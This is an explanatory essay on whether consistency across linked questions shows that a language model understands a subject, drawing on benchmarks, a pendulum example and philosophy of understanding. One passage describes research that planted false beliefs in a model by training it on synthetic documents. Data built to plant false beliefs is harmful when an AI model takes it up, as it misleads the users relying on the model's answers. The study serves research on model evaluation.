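# Can consistency across related questions show whether a model understands?

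## What is being tested: accuracy, consistency and understanding

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Companies train these models further to answer questions and carry out tasks, and products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Researchers mostly measure how good a model is with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. One of the best known, MMLU, has some 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics, including anatomy and law (Ananya, *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*).

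High benchmark scores have led people to say that models understand the subjects tested. Understanding here means grasping how the parts of a subject depend on one another. Philosophers disagree about whether this grasp is an ability, a kind of knowledge or an inner representation. One right answer is weak evidence of understanding, because a blind guess on a four-option question is right one time in four, and a person who has memorized the answer is right every time.

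Cognitive Wonderland's *Understanding understanding*, an essay by a data science teacher, describes students who cannot program but still finish their assignments by copying the tutorial code and changing a few values. Altering the requirements a little would distinguish them from the students who can program, because only those who can program know what each line of code contributes. The usual way to check a person's understanding is therefore to ask connected questions, including what-if questions about how an outcome would differ if some condition changed. It is less obvious that this check works on a language model, because a model is trained on far more text than any student has read, and that text may already include the connected questions.

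### Accuracy and consistency

Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. Consistency is agreement among answers to questions whose right answers are logically or causally linked, whether or not the answers are true. For example, someone who says that Paris is south of Lyon and that Lyon is north of Paris is consistent, though a map would show that both statements are false. If they said instead that each city is south of the other, they would be inconsistent, and a listener could tell without checking a map.

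To measure consistency, a tester needs question families, which are sets of questions built from one item so that the right answer to one fixes or constrains the right answers to the others. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, start one family from this item: if it is raining, the ground is wet; it is raining; is the ground wet? A second member changes the question to "Is the ground not wet?", so the right answer goes from yes to no. A third restates the rule as "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining", so the right answer is still yes. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the starting questions correctly, but got all five members right in only 60.3% of the families.

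Researchers use "consistency" to mean different things, so anyone reading a consistency score has to check which kind it measures. Gu and Chen count a family of questions as consistent only if every answer in it is correct, so a model whose answers agree with each other but are wrong fails. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) uses a looser measure, comparing a model's answer to a short factual question with its answer to the same question inside a longer request. A model scores well on this measure if both answers are right or both are wrong.

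People are not perfectly consistent either. *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025), a test of how well students understand why aircraft fly, splits one ranking question into 13 smaller items, partly to measure how consistent the students' thinking is. One item appears twice, and between 92% and 95% of the students gave the same answer both times. Requiring complete agreement from a model would therefore hold it to a higher standard than these students met.

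### A worked example: the pendulum

The psychologists Inhelder and Piaget used the pendulum to study how children and adolescents reason. The length of the string, the weight on the end, the height of release and the force of the push all look as if they might set the speed of the swing, and the child has to discover that only the length does. University of Central Florida's *The Simple Pendulum*, a chapter of an introductory physics textbook, gives the formula for the period, the time of one full swing there and back:

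T = 2π√(L/g)

Here L is the length in metres and g is the strength of gravity, about 9.8 m/s² on Earth. Gravity pulls a displaced bob (the weight on the string) back towards its lowest point. For small swings, the pull is proportional to the displacement, with a constant k = mg/L, where m is the mass of the bob. Anything that moves under such a force has the period 2π√(m/k). Replacing k with mg/L cancels the mass, because gravity pulls a heavier bob more strongly but the bob is also harder to move by the same factor.

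A 1 m pendulum therefore has a period of about 2.0 seconds on Earth. On the Moon, where gravity is 1.62 m/s² according to NASA, its period is about 4.9 seconds. The period is proportional to the square root of the length, so a string four times as long doubles it. The mass of the bob doesn't affect the period.

Now suppose that three people take a test on pendulums.

The *solver* knows the relation and works each answer out from it.

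The *believer* consistently thinks that heavier bobs swing faster, and specifically that a bob four times as heavy swings twice as fast. The believer's predicted periods happen to be correct for a 1 kg bob. This kind of mistake is common. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* reviews many experiments in which people, including some university physics students, expected heavy objects to fall faster than light ones.

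The *crammer* has memorized the answers printed at the back of the textbook chapter and nothing else.

The first three questions in the table have printed answers and the last three do not. The bob's mass is 1 kg unless the question gives another.

| Question | Solver (correct) | Believer | Crammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the period of a 1 m pendulum on Earth? | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| What does doubling the length do to the period? | Multiplies it by 1.41 | Multiplies it by 1.41 | Multiplies it by 1.41 |
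| Do a 10 kg and a 100 kg bob swing differently? | No | Yes, the heavy one is about three times as fast | No |
| What is the period of a 4 m pendulum on the Moon? | 9.9 s | 9.9 s | A guess |
| What length on the Moon keeps time with 1 m on Earth? | About 17 cm | About 17 cm | A guess |
| A clockmaker replaces a 1 kg bob with a 4 kg one. How must the length change to keep time? | Not at all | It must be four times as long | A guess |

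On the printed questions, the crammer and the solver each get three right, and the believer gets two. Over all six questions, the believer gets four right and the crammer gets three, plus any lucky guesses. Whether the crammer or the believer scores higher therefore depends on which questions the tester chose, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show why each one made mistakes.

The questions about the Moon expose the crammer because they combine a length and a gravity that don't appear together in the book. The clockmaker question exposes the crammer through inconsistency, because the crammer has just said that mass makes no difference, and any guess other than "not at all" contradicts that.

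The believer never slips like this, because all the believer's answers about mass follow from the false belief that heavier bobs swing faster. On that belief, a clock with a heavier bob runs fast, and lengthening the string is the right way to correct it. These answers are consistent but wrong, so a tester who checks only for agreement will pass both the believer and the solver. A question about mass, marked against the behavior of real pendulums, can distinguish them. In the University of Colorado's classroom demonstration *Twin Pendulums*, two pendulums of equal length and different mass stay in step over many swings.

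More questions might make the believer doubt the rule, though. Two 1 kg bobs could swing together, side by side on equal strings, and then be joined with a drop of glue. The believer's rule implies that the pair, now a single 2 kg bob, must speed up, although the glue pulls on neither of them. Galileo used a similar argument against the idea that heavy bodies fall faster. The believer could still accept the odd result about the bobs and remain consistent, so the argument doesn't refute the belief.

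Even the solver's formula holds only for small swings, under about 15° according to the textbook. Wider swings take slightly longer. *Lessons from pendulums* (2025), a comparison of three university lab activities, notes that introductory courses often ask students to find this small departure from the formula. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) includes it in a test for AI systems that predict how physical scenes unfold. A pendulum released from 30° should take about 1.3% longer per swing than one released from 15°, but a solver with only the formula would say that the two take equal time. A claim of understanding therefore needs a stated scope, meaning the range of questions it covers and how often each kind occurs.

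Some real models resemble the believer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared accuracy with consistency across reworded questions. Among larger models, the two rose together (a correlation of 0.79). Among models with up to 15 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (−0.51). *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports a similar split for models that carry out tasks in several steps. Models were right 82–87% of the time on tasks where they took nearly the same steps on every run, and 41–65% of the time where their steps varied a lot. By one scoring method, this pattern reversed on the hardest tasks for three of the four models. Consistency is useful evidence of correctness overall, but it is least reliable when the questions are hard or the model is weak.

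### Three rival explanations of a good score

When a model does well on a test, understanding is one explanation. There are three others to rule out.

The model may be recalling answers it saw in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes testing three leading models for traces of a 500-problem programming benchmark. For some of the tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or the exact wording of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's identification number. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes a milder form of recall. A model that has seen 10,000 school mathematics problems of one type may solve the next by following a familiar pattern, even if that problem is new, whereas a model that has seen only three probably has to work it out.

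The model may be responding to superficial cues, which are features of the question or the options that correlate with the right answer for reasons unrelated to the subject. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a question where "soda" is the only drink among the options, so a test-taker can pick it as the odd one out. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to choose among the options without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on the harder MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. On the second version of TruthfulQA, a two-option test about common misconceptions, it reached 83%.

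These numbers show that the cues exist but, as Chandak and colleagues note, not that a model uses them when it can also read the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) also hid the questions, then read the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. Some of it was shallow (one model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number), but more often the model recalled facts about the options or tried to reconstruct the missing question. On ARC, a set of school science questions, when a model reconstructed a question and then answered correctly, it had guessed the original question 83% of the time. Guessing the question takes some knowledge of science, so a correct answer without it warrants a closer look but does not prove that the model used a trick.

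A model may have a coherent but false picture of a subject. Its answers will then be consistent, and they will be right wherever the error doesn't matter. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) produced this deliberately in *Believe It or Not*. They trained a model on tens of thousands of artificial documents that supported a false claim, for instance that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the true figure is about 350°F). The false claim affected not only the model's direct answers about baking but also its code for a smart oven, its account of safety rules in bakery kitchens and its estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining equipment. A tester who checked only whether these answers were consistent with each other would have found little wrong.

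The model did not apply every implanted falsehood so consistently. After training on documents claiming that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it actually weakens with the square), the model used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when researchers asked it to criticize a text containing it. The result of a consistency test on a family of physics problems would therefore have depended on whether the family included a request for criticism.

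### Whether a model understands, and whether to rely on it

People can use a test of this kind to find out whether the model understands the subject, or whether they can rely on it for a particular task. A reader of the results should keep these two purposes apart.

The pendulum example shows how the answers can differ. A clockmaker who only fits 1 kg bobs could rely on the believer, who always gets the period right for those bobs. But the clockmaker should check the work of a solver who makes an arithmetic slip in every tenth calculation, even if that solver understands pendulums well. A machine that only looked up stored answers could be entirely dependable on the questions in its table.

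Still, the two are connected. Unlike the crammer, someone who understands why the mass cancels can be expected to handle a bob that no tester thought of. Real work keeps producing questions that were not on the test, so this matters most for delegation, where a model decides or acts without a person checking each result.

The same results can also look different for the two purposes. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models reworded versions of factual and mathematical questions. Average accuracy usually moved by no more than five percentage points, but for some models up to 23% of the questions changed between right and wrong. The researchers therefore also report the share of questions a model gets right on at least one wording and the share it gets right on every wording. Success on at least one wording suggests that the model has the relevant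 knowledge. The share right on every wording is more useful to someone who will ask once, in whatever words come to mind, and then act on the answer.

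## Deciding what counts as understanding

A person can know the correct explanation of something without understanding it. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a house that burns down because of faulty wiring. The fire chief tells the owner's young child the cause, and because the chief is a reliable source, the child now knows why the house burned down. But Pritchard, quoted in Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, says the child does not understand why it happened, because the child has "no conception of how faulty wiring might cause a fire".

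A tester who asked only why the house burned down would give the child full marks. Follow-up questions would reveal the gap, because a child who only remembers the chief's words would have to guess whether the fire could have started with the electricity off, or whether a faulty water pipe would have been as dangerous. Alison Hills, another philosopher, gives a moral version of the case. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because modern farms make animals suffer, and that someone learns this from a reliable authority. That person may still have no idea whether it is wrong to eat fish, or animals that live in better conditions.

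Grimm thinks Pritchard's verdict is too strict. If the child grasps that the house would still be standing had the wiring been sound, then the child understands a little and the fire chief understands much more. Grimm compares this with chopping onions. Most people know that the onions are making their eyes water. A chemist also knows which sulfur compounds do it, and can predict that another vegetable containing them would have the same effect. If only the chemist counted as understanding, someone could then require an explanation in terms of basic physics, and hardly anyone would count as understanding anything.

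If understanding comes in degrees, a tester has to say how much is enough. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives the example of a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around it. This may count as understanding in a classroom but not in a university seminar, although the child knows the same amount in both.

### Understanding as an ability

On one family of accounts, the fire chief, unlike the child, can work out what would happen if things were different. These accounts draw heavily on James Woodward's theory of explanation. Siegel's *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility* summarizes the theory as saying that X explains Y when intervening on X would change Y in a predictable way, given the right background conditions. An intervention is a change to X that comes from outside and affects Y only through X. A good explanation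 therefore lets people answer a range of what-if questions.

Interventions matter because one quantity can predict another without explaining it. The length of a pendulum's string can be calculated from its period and the strength of gravity, but the period does not explain the length. Lengthening the string slows the pendulum, whereas slowing the pendulum by taking it to the Moon does not change the string's length. A tester should therefore ask about changes as well as observations, because someone who has the dependence backwards can still correctly say that the slower of two pendulums has the longer string.

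Grimm has also described what a person needs to answer what-if questions. Psychologists sometimes draw a system of causes as a map, where each point is a quantity that can vary and each arrow shows what depends on what. A map of the pendulum would have one arrow from length to period, another from gravity to period, and none from mass. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Grimm calls these maps "mobile". A person who has properly taken one in doesn't just agree that the arrows exist, but can also change the value at one point and anticipate what else will change and what will stay the same.

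Hills divides the ability into six parts, which she calls cognitive control. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, lists them in general terms, and a clock can serve as an example. Pendulum clocks tend to lose time in summer because heat makes the pendulum longer. Someone who understands why a clock is running slow believes that it is slow and that the longer pendulum is the reason. In the right circumstances, they can also:

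1. follow someone else's explanation of why the clock is slow;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. conclude, from the information that the pendulum has become longer, that the clock will (probably) run slow;
4. draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, for instance that the clock will run fast if cold weather shortens the pendulum;
5. give the longer pendulum as the right explanation when they hear that the clock is slow;
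6. give the right explanation in the similar case, from the fast clock to the shorter pendulum.

The fourth and sixth abilities are the most useful to a tester. Someone who had memorized a paragraph about clocks in summer could show most of the others, but would need more than that paragraph to answer questions about winter.

In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) quote a criterion for understanding from the philosopher of science Henk de Regt. Scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is internally consistent. A theory is intelligible to them if they can recognize its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. For example, someone might see at once that a pendulum must swing more slowly on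 the Moon because weaker gravity pulls the bob back less strongly. Calculating a period of 4.9 seconds from the formula does not by itself show this ability. To test intelligibility, one would therefore ask which way a quantity changes, without giving numbers.

Daniel Wilkenfeld argues that to understand a thing is to have a mental representation of it that one can modify to draw useful inferences about the thing or to handle it effectively. Which inferences count as useful depends on the context. For example, a clockmaker and a physicist may both understand pendulums but need to do different things with their representations.

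Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski measure a person's understanding by how many what-if inferences the person can draw correctly and how precise those inferences are. This suits a tester because it turns understanding into something to count. Siegel objects that counting leaves something out. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, he writes a letter of recommendation that gets someone a job. There the person meets their future partner, and years later they have grandchildren who would not otherwise exist. Siegel compares two accounts of this. One mentions the job, the meeting and the children. The other mentions that Lewis admired the person's dissertation, that the letter went by post and that a hiring committee member admired Lewis. By Siegel's count, both support equally many what-if inferences, but only the first makes clear how a letter could lead to grandchildren.

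Siegel concludes that understanding also requires grasping how each event bears on the outcome, as in a story. A tester can conclude, more modestly, that the choice of what-if questions matters as well as their number. Someone who had heard only about the post and the committee could not say what would have happened if the couple had never met, so a question about that step would distinguish the two listeners even though their totals are equal.

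### Ability or inner representation

A test measures performance, and philosophers disagree about whether good performance is understanding or only a sign of it. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues distinguish ability-based accounts, on which understanding consists in what a system can do, from model-based accounts, on which it consists in what the system has inside. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of measurements, and EQUATION uses the formula d = ½gt², where d is the distance, g the strength of gravity and t the time. The formula ignores air resistance, so EQUATION gets only 76% of the answers right on a test where LOOK-UP gets 83%.

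Someone who equates understanding with the test score must say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. On a model-based account, EQUATION understands them better because it represents how distance depends on time. Defenders of an ability-based account can reach the same verdict by asking about a time that is not in the table, which EQUATION can answer and LOOK-UP cannot. The two kinds of account will often agree about a system once the tester has asked enough new questions, but they differ on what the answers establish. On a model-based account, even a perfect score is only indirect evidence of understanding, and Ned Block's imaginary machine that runs on look-up tables is a well-known attempt to show how it could mislead.

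Model-based accounts also face a difficulty, because their defenders must say which internal properties matter. Chen and colleagues point out that people would hesitate to say someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if the person kept misapplying it, even if a brain scan showed that the law was stored there. A tester who prefers a model-based account therefore still needs to ask questions to find out whether an internal representation affects the system's answers.

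### Where consistency comes in

Whether consistency is part of understanding, or only a sign of it, depends on what a person grasps when they understand something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Jaegwon Kim, presents two possibilities. A person might grasp relations among their own beliefs, for instance that "the bar will rust" follows from what they believe about metal and damp air. Or they might grasp relations in the world, for instance that damp air makes the bar rust.

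Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding a subject means grasping "explanatory and conceptual connections between various pieces of information" about it. He likens these connections to the coherence that some philosophers think justifies beliefs. On this view, a person who gives conflicting answers about a subject lacks part of what understanding consists of. But Kvanvig thinks the beliefs must be true as well as coherent, so the believer in the pendulum example, who consistently thinks that heavier bobs swing faster, would fail his test.

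According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, Linda Zagzebski holds that understanding involves internal consistency and "transparency" to the person who has it, and does not always require true beliefs. On this view, the believer could understand pendulums. But two people could also understand a subject equally well while each denied everything the other believed about it, and a coherent hallucination could count as understanding of real events. The view also doesn't fit the way people talk. A student who gets a bad grade may say, "I thought I understood this, but I didn't", which makes little sense if feeling that everything fits together is enough for understanding.

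These objections seem strong enough to rule out a test that checks only for agreement, though such a test might still measure something worth knowing. Grimm uses "subjective understanding" to mean a grasp of how claims fit together, whether or not they are true, and the believer clearly has that.

Some philosophers, such as Grimm and Kim, think that people grasp dependence in the world. On this view, consistency is a by-product. The facts about pendulums, for example, do not contradict each other, so anyone who gets them all right will be consistent. If a tester already knows that every answer in a question family is correct, checking that the answers agree adds nothing. Checking consistency is most useful when the tester has no answer key but can still spot a contradiction.

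De Regt's criterion falls between these positions because it requires explanations to be internally consistent and to fit the evidence. Michael Strevens connects the two positions differently. In his view, a person grasps how a conclusion follows from premises, and the right kind of argument mirrors how the effect follows from its causes.

Donald Davidson gave coherence a still more basic role. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973) and later papers, he asked how an interpreter could make sense of a stranger's language without a dictionary. The interpreter needs to know the stranger's beliefs to work out what the words mean, but also needs the meanings to work out the beliefs. Davidson argued that the interpreter must therefore start by assuming that the stranger's beliefs are mostly true and mostly fit together. Without this assumption, any translation would be as good as any other. Suppose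 a stranger uses a certain word whenever a pendulum is in view, but also says that the thing has no weight, never moves and is divisible by three. The interpreter should conclude that the word does not mean "pendulum", rather than that the stranger has very odd beliefs about pendulums.

If Davidson is right, nobody can have beliefs about a subject without broad coherence. A model whose answers about physics conflicted everywhere would then have no view of physics, not even a mistaken one. But his argument allows for some contradictions, and he didn't say how many are too many. It sets a minimum level of coherence, which the believer easily meets. The argument is also about belief, and Chen and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about whether current AI systems have any beliefs. For instance, Slocum and colleagues trained a model that both used a false law of gravity and criticized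 it, so an interpreter would struggle to say which law it believed.

### Whether the abilities are more than knowledge

Some philosophers accept that people who understand have these abilities, but deny that this makes understanding different from knowledge. Emily Sullivan argues that ordinary knowledge already requires abilities. A driver knows that a traffic light is red only if they would have noticed had it been green. She applies this to a basement fire that starts when old 9-volt batteries touch a cardboard box. She thinks anyone who really knows the cause could also tell that AA batteries would not have started the fire.

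Khalifa similarly argues in *EMU Defended* that the abilities involved in understanding are just the reliable abilities involved in knowing a correct explanation. His opponent, Mark Newman, describes a person who has memorized that a difference in air pressure above and below the wing keeps a plane in the air, but who can't explain how a hang-glider or a helicopter stays up. Newman infers that a second person, who can explain this, has a skill as well as knowledge. Khalifa replies that the second person simply knows more, because she also knows the explanation for hang-gliders and has a more detailed grasp of how pressure keeps a wing up.

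Morita defends the difference by arguing that people use abilities to gain knowledge but acquire abilities when they come to understand. In his example, Alice reads in a chemistry textbook that ammonia molecules are polar (slightly positive on one side and slightly negative on the other) because they are pyramid-shaped. She knows this because she can tell that the textbook is reliable. She then reads that water molecules are bent. If she cannot infer that water is also polar, she does not understand why ammonia is, even though she can still judge textbooks as well as before. Morita makes the same point about the batteries. A daughter who trusts the fire marshal knows that 9-volt batteries caused the fire but may not know whether AA batteries would have.

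Xingming Hu imagines a child who says that a toy car is moving because she pushed it, but cannot say what would have happened if she had not pushed it. Hu concludes that the child does not even know the cause, so knowing a cause must involve answering some what-if questions. Morita agrees that the child needs to answer this one, but says that she can do so just by understanding what "cause" means. Someone who knows that A caused B can usually infer that B would not have happened without A, whatever A and B are.

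A test of understanding should contain few questions that a model can answer from the wording alone. For example, a model that has read "the house burned down because of faulty wiring" can work out from the word "because" that the house would not have burned down if the wiring had been sound. To say whether the fire could have started with the power switched off, it needs some idea of how wiring causes fires.

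A tester does not have to settle whether understanding is a kind of knowledge. Hannon's *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding* lists Woodward, Khalifa and Grimm among those who think it is, and Hills, Pritchard and de Regt among those who disagree. Both sides consider what-if questions important. If a model answers a wide range of them correctly, Khalifa can say it knows many explanations, and Hills can say it has cognitive control.

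The two sides do disagree about whether understanding requires belief, as knowledge does. Wilkenfeld describes an expert, Richard, who correctly suspects that failed O-ring seals destroyed the *Challenger* space shuttle and has a detailed account of how. A cover-up then produces so much misleading evidence that he is only 30% confident in his explanation. Wilkenfeld thinks Richard still understands the explosion. Hannon doubts this, since Richard would not name the O-rings if asked for the cause. On a test, Richard would do badly if asked why the shuttle exploded, but very well if asked what would follow from a failed O-ring. A tester who wants to know what a model can work out, whatever it believes, should therefore state the assumption in the question.

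### Idealized theories and understanding without words

Requiring truth for understanding also causes problems in science, where many useful theories are not strictly true. Copernicus thought that the Earth moves around the Sun in a circle. Kepler showed that the path is an ellipse, and later physicists revised the picture again. Catherine Elgin argues that Copernicus understood the planets better than his predecessors, although a central claim of his theory was false. She similarly credits a second-grader who thinks that humans descended from apes with some grasp of evolution, even though humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor that was not, strictly speaking, an ape. De Regt also finds a truth requirement unattractive, because it would mean that much of past and present science gives no understanding.

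According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pritchard replies that people can use a theory without believing it. Physicists use the ideal gas law knowing that it describes a gas that does not exist. A physicist who took the law literally would understand gases less well than one who treated it as a convenient fiction. This reply works for the gas law, which teachers present as an idealization, but it works less well for Copernicus, who believed in his circles. Elgin's weaker conclusion, that someone can have a partial understanding while holding some false beliefs, seems right for both Copernicus and the child.

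The pendulum formula is an idealization as well, because it leaves out the effect of wide swings. Someone who knows this understands pendulums better than someone who applies the formula at any angle. A tester can check for this knowledge by asking where the formula stops working. A tester whose answer key comes from the simple formula may mark a model wrong for giving a more accurate answer.

Another objection to ability-based accounts concerns people who cannot say what they understand. An experienced mechanic may know from the sound of an engine what adjusting a part will do, but be unable to explain it. Lacking the second of Hills's six abilities, explaining in one's own words, would count against the mechanic's understanding, and Zagzebski and others think it should. In their view, people can have knowledge that they cannot put into words, like workers who can tell male chicks from female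 ones without being able to say how, but it would be odd to say that someone understood the American Civil War and could not explain anything about it. Grimm disagrees and accepts that people can understand something without being able to put it into words. Some philosophers add that people can learn how a thing works by handling it, before they have any description of it.

People mostly learn about the Civil War in words, so it may not be a fair comparison with an engine. A tester can allow for both cases by accepting predictions and successful adjustments as well as explanations. Fluent explanations can also suggest understanding that isn't there. Frank Keil's research, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets off the ground or how pedals drive a bicycle when they are quite wrong. De Regt accordingly separates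 the feeling of understanding from understanding itself, and a tester should give a model no credit for saying that it understands something.

### A proposed benchmark for scientific understanding

Barman and colleagues, including de Regt, turned the ability view into a plan for a test. They argue that people judge each other's understanding by behavior, such as exam answers, and rarely by inspecting what goes on inside. They see no reason to treat machines differently, or to assume that only a mechanism like the human brain can produce understanding. The comparison with exams is weaker for a language model, though, because the answers may have been in its training data.

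According to their criterion, the degree to which an agent (a person or a machine) scientifically understands a phenomenon depends on how far it meets three conditions:

- It has a sufficiently complete representation of the phenomenon. *What-questions* test this by asking for information, such as the charge of the electron.
- It can produce explanations that are internally consistent and fit the evidence. *Why-questions* test this.
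- It can draw a broad range of relevant and correct inferences about how things would be different in other circumstances. *What-if questions* test this.

Despite the word "representation", the first condition requires only access to information, which may come from memory, a database or the internet. Why-questions can ask about a single fact, a contrast (why did this patient get better with the treatment, and not that one?) or a resemblance (why do hedgehogs and bears both hibernate?). Barman and colleagues recommend unusual contrasts because the agent is less likely to find a ready-made answer. What-if questions can change a quantity within the system, such as the stiffness of a spring with a weight on it, or bring in something from outside, such as the spring breaking. Both types are useful, because a formula for the period is enough to answer the question about stiffness, but answering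 the question about breaking requires knowing when the formula no longer applies.

A reviewer asked why they did not use only what-if questions, since these are the most demanding. They answered that this would lose information. In their view, anyone who can answer what-if questions should also be able to answer why-questions, but some agents have a less sophisticated understanding and can explain a phenomenon without being able to say how it would change. A test with only what-if questions would give such an agent the same score as one that knew nothing, and would not show how close it was to the next level.

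This is a good reason for asking all three kinds of question. The assumption behind it is less secure, because the mechanic who can predict what an adjustment will do but cannot explain it has the abilities in the opposite order. Separate scores for each kind would let a tester see such cases.

The proposed overall score is a weighted count of correct answers. Experts in each field would write questions that cover a representative range of the phenomenon, keep the answers off the internet, and set different score thresholds for different purposes. Barman and colleagues require each explanation to be internally consistent, but their scoring rule has no separate mark for agreement between answers to different questions. The believer, who has one false rule, and the crammer, who has no rule, could therefore get the same score.

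Barman and colleagues also suggest a way to test whether an agent can pass its understanding on. Mario Krenn and colleagues had proposed that an AI system understands a theory if it can teach the theory to a human student so well that a referee cannot tell the student's explanations from the system's. Barman and colleagues point out that a good teacher could fail because of a poor student, and that a teacher and student who were equally wrong would pass. They would instead test the student before and after the lessons, with different questions each time, and test the teacher separately.

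The benchmark seems to have remained a proposal. Caron (2023) presented the topic to particle physicists in *Examining the Scientific Understanding of Large Language Models in Particle Physics* before the paper came out. Barman, Caron and colleagues (2025) mention the benchmark again in *Large Physics Models*, a plan for AI models designed for physics, but say that no existing benchmark specifically targets scientific understanding. de Jong and De Haro (2025) extend the approach to technology in *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*. They match different what-if questions to people who operate, design or find new uses for a device, since a taxi driver can understand a car well enough to drive it but not well enough to repair it. They do not offer a way to calculate a score.

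Other researchers have built somewhat similar tests. *SciKnowEval* contains about 28,000 questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science, sorted into five levels: memory, comprehension, reasoning, discernment and application. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) introduces WhatIf-Bench, a set of 220 open-ended what-if questions about science and technology, history and society, and combinations of these. It also includes a method for grading models' explanations. Because all 220 are what-if questions, a low score would not show whether a model lacked the facts, could not explain them or could not apply the explanation to a changed situation.

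## Asking the same thing in different words and in logically linked forms

Researchers have tested language models with question families for years. ParaRel (Elazar et al., 2021) tested whether a model completed a factual sentence the same way when the sentence was reworded. BECEL (2022) added relations such as negation and transitivity. Language models of that period often contradicted themselves. Current models do much better on easy rewordings, so the choice of relations now matters more.

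### Building a question family

Suppose a tester starts from the question "Does a pendulum take longer to swing back and forth on a longer string?" The right answer is yes. The tester can use six relations to add questions to the family, and each relation has a pitfall.

A *paraphrase* keeps the question's meaning and therefore its answer, as in "If I lengthen the string, will each full swing take more time?" Some rewordings look harmless but change the question. "Does the bob move more slowly on a longer string?" sounds similar, but the answer is no, because a bob released from the same angle on a longer string travels farther and moves faster.

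*Negation* reverses the answer, as in "Is it false that a pendulum takes longer to swing on a longer string?" A tester can also put "not" into an open question. "What is not the capital of Spain?" has many right answers, but Madrid isn't one of them.

The *contrapositive* of "if P, then Q" is "if not Q, then not P", and the two are always true or false together. If a clock runs slow whenever its pendulum gets longer, then a clock that is not running slow has a pendulum that has not gotten longer. The converse, "if Q, then P", is easy to confuse with the contrapositive but does not follow. A clock can also run slow because gravity is weaker, as it is on the Moon.

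*Entailment* runs in one direction. Doubling a pendulum's length makes its period about 41% longer. Anyone who says that it adds at least 40% must also say that it adds at least 10%, but someone who accepts the 10% and rejects the 40% is wrong but consistent. Only one of the four possible pairs of yes-or-no answers is contradictory, so someone answering by coin flip would pass the consistency check three times in four, compared with half the time on a pair of paraphrases.

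Testing *transitivity* takes three questions. If clock A is slower than clock B, and B is slower than C, then A is slower than C. Categories can form a chain too. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), which generates test questions from databases of facts, gives the example that a golden retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal.

*Category membership* means that what is true of every member of a class is true of each one. If every simple pendulum swings more slowly on the Moon, then so does one with a lead bob. The tester has to write "every" because looser generalizations, such as "birds fly", have exceptions, such as penguins. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, asked older language models how plausible events were, such as one thing knitting another, and found that their judgments were inconsistent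 when he replaced specific terms with broader ones.

A family of related questions should include at least one whose correct answer differs from the rest. Otherwise, a model that answers yes to every question will look perfectly consistent.

### Scoring a family

There are three common scores.

- *Pairwise consistency* is the share of pairs of questions in a family whose two answers could both be right.
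- *Whole-family consistency* is the share of families in which all the answers could be right together.
- *Whole-family correctness* is the share of families in which all the answers are right.

The table applies them to one family of five yes-or-no questions, where the right answer to any one fixes the other four.

| How the model answers | Accuracy | Pairwise consistency | Whole-family consistency | Whole-family correctness |
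|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five right | 100% | 100% | Pass | Pass |
| All five wrong in the same way | 0% | 100% | Pass | Fail |
| Four right, one slip | 80% | 60% | Fail | Fail |
| Coin flips (on average) | 50% | 50% | Passes 6% of the time | Passes 3% of the time |

One slip in five answers lowers the pairwise score a lot because the odd answer conflicts with the other four, making four of the ten pairs inconsistent. A model that is always wrong in the same way, like the believer on questions about mass, gets a perfect score on both consistency measures.

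Checking answers two at a time can also miss a contradiction. Suppose a model says A is slower than B, B is slower than C, and A is not slower than C. Any two of these answers could be true together, so every pair passes, but the three cannot all be true. Families of questions built on transitivity therefore need a score for whether all the answers are consistent together.

### Logical rewordings

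Gu and Chen measured whole-family correctness on their benchmark, CRTBench, which has 350 families of five questions. It covers seven kinds of reasoning with 50 families each, including nested negation, conditional fallacies and rules about "all" and "some". The researchers reviewed every starting question by hand and then audited the rewordings. In April 2026 they asked several models to answer each question with yes, no or "cannot be determined".

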